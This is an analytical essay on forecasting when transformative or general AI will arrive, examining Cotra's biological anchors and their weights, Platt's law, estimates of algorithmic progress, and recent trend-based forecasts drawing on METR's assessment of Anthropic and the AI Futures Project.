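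Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI looks much less impressive on real work than on benchmarks. He uses data published by OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI, where tasks are messier than in a benchmark. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which Naam thinks favors tidy tasks.

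His data are a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. They are weaker evidence of a stall, since they cover a few months at two companies and still show growth. Staff may also give the systems harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Progress inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is based on 11 weeks of work with internal data, including results for unreleased models.

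The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI, mostly as an assistant, but considered that share very uncertain.

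METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, compute or data. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further cautions from METR about the acceleration: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

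Epoch AI found a similar limit. It detected an acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, areas that developers had targeted and where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a machine learning benchmark that gives models no outside tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed one. Kapoor and his co-authors would expect this pattern. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that the gains also extend to work that is harder to check, but the index is too new to show whether progress on it has sped up.

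### What a stall would look like

A stall would mean that the best scores stay flat on tasks with plenty of room to improve, while developers use much more compute and keep trying new methods. Training compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or 25-fold in two years. If the best score on the Remote Labor Index were still around 41% in late 2028 after that much growth, it would be strong evidence that something was blocking progress on ordinary paid work. If scores on programming tests rose over the same period, the stall would be limited to work that is hard to check.

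Capability could appear to have stalled even if it hasn't. Models might have reached the top of a test, as they nearly have on single tries at Humanity's First Exam. Developers might also have stopped increasing compute, or be keeping their best models to themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means AI systems that improve themselves), points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. But the acceleration is clear once the unreleased models are included.

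Slower progress wouldn't be enough to show a stall either. Krajewski's formula predicts that a model's gains shrink once its score is high, so a forecaster should first check whether the slowdown is larger than the formula predicted. A more direct test for the kind of ability that Sutskever and LeCun think is missing would be to give a model a job it has never seen and record how much it improves over six months. If the model was no better at the end than in its first week, that would confirm their criticism, even if it started at a high level.

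### New methods and old recipes

If capability keeps rising until it is general, that would refute the prediction that AI would stall, but it wouldn't show that any particular recipe could have got there with more compute alone. Between GPT-4 and the models of late 2026, developers added reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, let models use tools, and changed the training data. Nobody tried GPT-4's original recipe with a thousand times more compute.

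The closest thing to such a test is GPT-4.5, a larger model without the new reasoning training. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, it scored above GPT-4o but below o1 on capability. More pretraining still helped, but reasoning training helped more. One model can't show where progress with the older training method would have levelled off, or whether that would have happened before it produced general capability.

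The acceleration at Anthropic is even weaker evidence of what compute alone can do. If METR is right that faster growth in compute didn't cause it, the extra speed came from improvements in how the company uses its compute. That is a reason to expect general AI sooner, but it doesn't show that Cotra's brain-sized network, trained with 2020 methods, would have worked.

Developers change methods when they find something that gives more capability for the same money, whether or not the old method still had room to improve, so a switch does not show that the old method had stopped working. If someone trains a generally capable system in 2028 with 1e28 FLOP, that figure will be an upper bound on the compute needed with 2028 methods. It will not show whether 2020 methods would have been enough at 1e35 FLOP, and by then nobody will have much reason to pay for that experiment.

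## How forecasters weight reference classes, and how their forecasts fared

Nobody is likely to find out how far the methods of 2020 could have gone with enough compute, so forecasters have to estimate it from comparable cases, and they disagree about which cases are comparable.

The reference class problem is that a single case belongs to many classes, which can imply different probabilities. Suppose half of the new businesses in a town last five years, but only a third of new food shops do, and four out of five shops whose owner already runs another one. A new bakery whose owner already runs another shop belongs to all three groups. The last group resembles it most, but may contain only five shops.

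Training a generally capable AI also belongs to several reference classes. One is learning what an adult knows, which a child does with about 1e24 FLOP. Another is searching for a design that produces intelligence, which took evolution about 1e41 FLOP, or 17 orders of magnitude more. A third is training neural networks, which suggests figures in between.

### Cotra's weights

Cotra didn't choose a single class. She treated each anchor as a hypothesis about the least compute that would produce transformative AI with 2020 methods, and gave each one a probability:

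| Hypothesis | Original median (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e27 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | None | 10% | 100% |

She set some of the weights by working up from the bottom of the table. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would, which left 10% for evolution. She gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might take up most of the training compute. She favoured the medium horizon most. She thought shortcuts could plausibly reduce the experience a model needed for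 each piece of feedback by a factor of 100 to 1,000, even when it seemed to need months.

The cumulative weight passes 50% within the medium-horizon hypothesis, so that hypothesis's median of 3e34 FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the centre of the whole distribution.

Cotra put only a 10% probability on general AI needing more compute than her evolution estimate of about 1e41 FLOP, for three reasons. AI systems had already matched some evolved abilities with vastly less compute, developers could avoid some of natural selection's waste, and hardly anyone had thought about training runs that large. With that much compute, a developer could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020 and still give it far more data than existing trends implied. Experts who doubted deep learning mostly weren't considering such a run, so she didn't take their doubts as strong evidence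 that it would fail. She thought 25% was defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

The third reason is weaker than the others. If experts can't judge a run of that size, they have little basis for confidence that it would succeed either. The 10% also leaves out the risk that developers couldn't get suitable data or training environments.

### Removing what companies had already tried

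Before setting the weights, Cotra reduced the probability on amounts of compute that companies could already afford, doing for every hypothesis what she had done for the lifetime anchor. She kept none of the probability below 1e23 FLOP. Above that, the share she kept rose by 25 percentage points with each factor of ten, from 25% at 1e24 to 100% at 1e27.

The cut removed 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, about 10% of the short horizon's and less than 5% of each of the others'. A hypothesis that loses more in this way becomes less credible. If two hypotheses start with equal probability and only one loses 30%, its chance falls to 41% and the other's rises to 59%. Cotra allowed for the loss informally instead of calculating the weights this way, and described it as almost a factor of two, which is more than a 30% loss implies.

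### Do the weights matter?

Cotra acknowledged that the weights depended on intuitions that vary from person to person. Raising the last row from 10% to 25% and shrinking the others in proportion would keep the median within the medium-horizon hypothesis. But she could also see how someone might give only a one-third chance, instead of 80%, that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work. That would raise the median by more than three orders of magnitude, to above the long-horizon hypothesis's 1e38 FLOP.

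Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander tested the forecast by changing several inputs at once. He raised the weight on the lifetime hypothesis to 20%, dropped the genome hypothesis, and assumed lower spending on AI, slower economic growth and a slower fall in the price of compute. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to 2065.

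The test made the forecast look more robust than it was because it changed several inputs at once, and their effects partly cancelled out. Faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward, while lower spending and slower price falls push it back. Changing one input at a time would have shown how much each mattered.

Alexander also noticed that four of Cotra's six hypotheses gave dates within 20 years of 2050, even though their compute figures were so far apart. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because exponential growth turns large differences in compute into much smaller differences in time. Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half, and the compute requirement would halve every two to three. At those rates, a requirement a thousand times larger would be met only about eight years later.

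### Platt's law

Yudkowsky suspected that the agreement on 2050 also reflected Platt's law, a half-joking rule, named after Charles Platt, that forecasters always put powerful AI 30 years away. Moravec's forecast in 1988 was 22 years ahead, the novelist Vernor Vinge's in 1993 was 30, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's in 2001 was 22, and Cotra's was 32. Yudkowsky predicted that somebody would publish another biological estimate two years before the end of the world, with a date still 30 years away.

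*Biological Anchors* describes an attempt to check Platt's law. Barnett had drawn the law's 30-year line on a graph of past forecasts collected by AI Impacts, and it seemed to fit. Karnofsky suspected that people were ignoring the outliers when they looked at the graph. Barnett then ran a least-squares regression, and the result didn't look much like Platt's law, because it implied that a forecast made in 2020 should be more than 30 years ahead. When he removed every forecast of a date after 2100, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

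Barnett called the removal arbitrary. It also favours the law because it deletes long forecasts, especially recent ones. A forecast made in 1960 could extend 140 years ahead and stay on the graph, compared with only 80 years for one made in 2020.

Even if forecasts fit the law perfectly, that wouldn't show that a particular method was wrong. Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that its method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years, in which case the date wasn't receding. Forecasts have since moved closer. Cotra's median was 2040 by 2022, 18 years ahead, and some forecasters now expect that AI will be able to replace the best human researchers next year. These forecasts don't fit the law, though they could still be wrong.

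### A complicated model with a few important inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, would continue. If it does, somebody will eventually have enough compute for almost any method, including a rerun of evolution. Nostalgebraist added that readers should be wary of the forecast for algorithmic progress, because Cotra admitted she had researched it very little.

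In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model is still useful once you grant them. He now expects general AI to arrive before Moore's law fails, so the assumption that it would continue mattered less than nostalgebraist thought. But he accepts the broader complaint that the result depended on one or two inputs, and thinks the remark about algorithms identified the most important one.

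Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had made a related criticism. Cotra gave a probability distribution for the compute requirement, but single values for how fast algorithms would improve and compute would get cheaper. Hobbhahn thought this made the forecast overconfident, and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

### How the forecast turned out

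In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data in 2025. As Astral Codex Ten reports, most of the comparison applies to Cotra as well. She and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the data gave 10.7-fold. That figure combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with algorithms that need a third as much compute each year. (The two 3.6s are a coincidence, since one includes algorithmic progress and the other doesn't.)

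Over five years, the difference between annual growth factors of 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of about 230. Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close. She left out the trend towards longer training runs, which raised physical compute somewhat. But about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithms, which she had expected to improve by about 30% a year.

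Cotra based that rate mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the breakthrough system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI.

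This adjustment explains only about 30% of her error about algorithms. Her rate would have been 1.7-fold a year if she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, still far below 3-fold. Alexander blames the benchmark, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019 and researchers had already found most of the large gains on it. Measured progress can be ten times faster on harder tasks.

Going from GPT-3's compute to 3e34 FLOP would take about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and a little under 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median date was later than the 3.6-fold rate implies because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the date for general AI moved to 2030.

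Alexander points out that this matches what many people now expect, but agreeing with current opinion doesn't make a forecast successful. Crox's comparison tests Cotra's forecast of how fast developers would approach the compute requirement, but it can't test her estimate of the requirement itself because nobody has reached it. The dates would look equally good if the true requirement were 1e31 FLOP and progress then slowed down, or if it were 1e38 FLOP and progress sped up.

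Alexander also thinks METR's task lengths rule out the short-horizon hypothesis, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. That doesn't follow, because task length is a different quantity from Cotra's horizon, and a model that learns from short feedback might just need more training to become transformative.

Alexander has a stronger case about Yudkowsky's prediction of a new paradigm. He sees only one sharp change since 2020, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and doesn't think it was the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky described. However, Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come early either because deep learning worked quickly or because researchers replaced it, and the first now looks likely.

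### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the research, also finds that pretraining becomes several times more efficient each year. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues, who had put many benchmarks on a common scale, estimated about sixfold a year.

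The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the models that reached a given capability with less compute than any before them. It estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, including gains from training after pretraining.

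The next table shows what each rate would do to Cotra's central estimate. It starts with GPT-3 in 2020, lets physical compute grow 3.6-fold a year, and gives the year in which effective compute reaches 3e34 FLOP:

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 2036 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 2034 |
| Crox's comparison | 3-fold | 2031 |
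| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2028 |
| MIRI, low end | 16-fold | 2026 |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 2025 |

At the 60-fold rate, developers would have passed Cotra's central estimate last year, so either the requirement is higher than she thought or the rate doesn't apply to it. There is good reason to think it doesn't apply, because it measures how quickly developers learn to reproduce existing capabilities with less compute. They can do that by copying known methods and training on the outputs of stronger models, but they can't do either for a capability that no model has.

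A single rate is also a simplification because some gains, such as the one from switching to transformers, grow with scale.

### The anchors and actual training runs

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 1e26 FLOP. He attributes most of the recent capability growth to algorithms, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

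Companies had expected compute to grow faster. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 1e26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger.

To compare 1e26 FLOP with Cotra's figures, a forecaster has to convert it into the compute that 2020 methods would have needed. After six years of improvement at her rate of 1.3-fold a year, it is equivalent to about 5e26 FLOP. At threefold a year it is equivalent to 7e28 FLOP, and at sixfold, 5e30. The conversion assumes that 2020 methods could have reached the same results with enough compute.

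The result matters most for the lifetime hypothesis. Companies had passed a child's 1e24 FLOP long before, so that amount clearly isn't enough with the methods they used. Cotra had allowed for this by putting the median at 1e27. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 1e26 FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to about 70 times that median. No model has yet had effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so if she repeated her cut today, the hypothesis would lose more than half its probability. This doesn't count against Byrnes's version, because nobody has yet built an algorithm that learns like a brain.

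A model's economic effects can take years to appear, so the absence of an industrial revolution in 2026 is weaker evidence about models released that year than about older ones.

At a threefold rate, a run of 1e26 FLOP is within about two orders of magnitude of the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP, and at a sixfold rate it is within a factor of two. Developers will therefore probably test the short-horizon hypothesis within a few years. If they pass 1e31 FLOP by a wide margin without producing transformative AI, the hypothesis will lose credibility, as the lifetime hypothesis did.

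Kaplan's disclosure is almost no evidence about the higher anchors. Today's models are far below those anchors even after the most generous of these three conversions, so the models' shortcomings don't show that 3e34 or 1e41 FLOP would not be enough. The success of small runs doesn't refute an upper bound either, though it makes the higher figures less plausible as best guesses.

The disclosure also affects the conversion. Kaplan thinks outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind Claude models. If a model used 1e26 FLOP when researchers thought it had used 3e26, they attributed to compute a threefold improvement that came from algorithms. Estimates of algorithmic progress that relied on such figures may therefore be too low.

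### Forecasting from recent trends

Many forecasters now start from recent AI systems instead of brains. The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will be able to automate software engineering and then AI research. Its model still includes a compute requirement, but the group sets it by extrapolating measures of what AI systems can do.

At first the group used METR's measurements of task length. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called the trend in these measurements the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. They were forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the trend's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length that an automated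 coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

This second change exposes a weakness in the method. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to replacing engineers, or whether any finite length does. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

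months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the target is reached in May 2028. Raising the target to 32 adds less than four months.

The present uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff put it at 4. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027 and an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029.

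The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and each author chose how much weight to give each one, much as Cotra had done with her anchors.

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI was speeding up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now all think AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

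Several simple extrapolations support this. One extends the recent improvement in "research taste" (skill at choosing promising experiments) and gives the second half of 2027. Another uses Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated, and gives late 2027. A third extends staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. The group also ran its full model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which had a median of February 2027.

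All these methods use the recent history of AI development, mainly at a few companies, as their reference class. This class has clear advantages over brains and evolution. Its systems resemble the ones people want to forecast, and the forecast covers months or years instead of decades. The measurements also reflect improvements in algorithms and new kinds of training, so a forecaster doesn't need to know how much compute each model used.

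But the class contains few independent cases. METR's report, the automation figures and the staff surveys all concern Anthropic, so an error in how the company measures progress could affect several methods at once. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

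Forecasters also have to choose which part of the history to extend. The growth rate of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 90% in April 2024, so extending the trend of the previous two years would have predicted only about half the improvement that followed. Extending the trend of the fastest recent months could predict too much improvement. Naam argues that task lengths inside OpenAI are already growing far more slowly than these forecasts imply.

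Linear forecasts also depend on the choice of scale, because they assume that each point on an index represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Suppose a model's score rises from 10 to 20 to 30 in successive years. A straight line gives 40 next year. The square of the score is an equally correct measure of the same ability, but its values are 100, 400 and 900, and a straight line through the last two gives 1,400, which is a score of only about 37.

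In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that AI could replace human researchers in 2027, but puts the chance somewhat below 50%. He thinks some forecasters reacted too strongly to METR's report after paying too little attention to what AI companies had been saying for months. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have erred in both directions. In August it judged that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as its *AI 2027* scenario had predicted, and in November it estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of that scenario.
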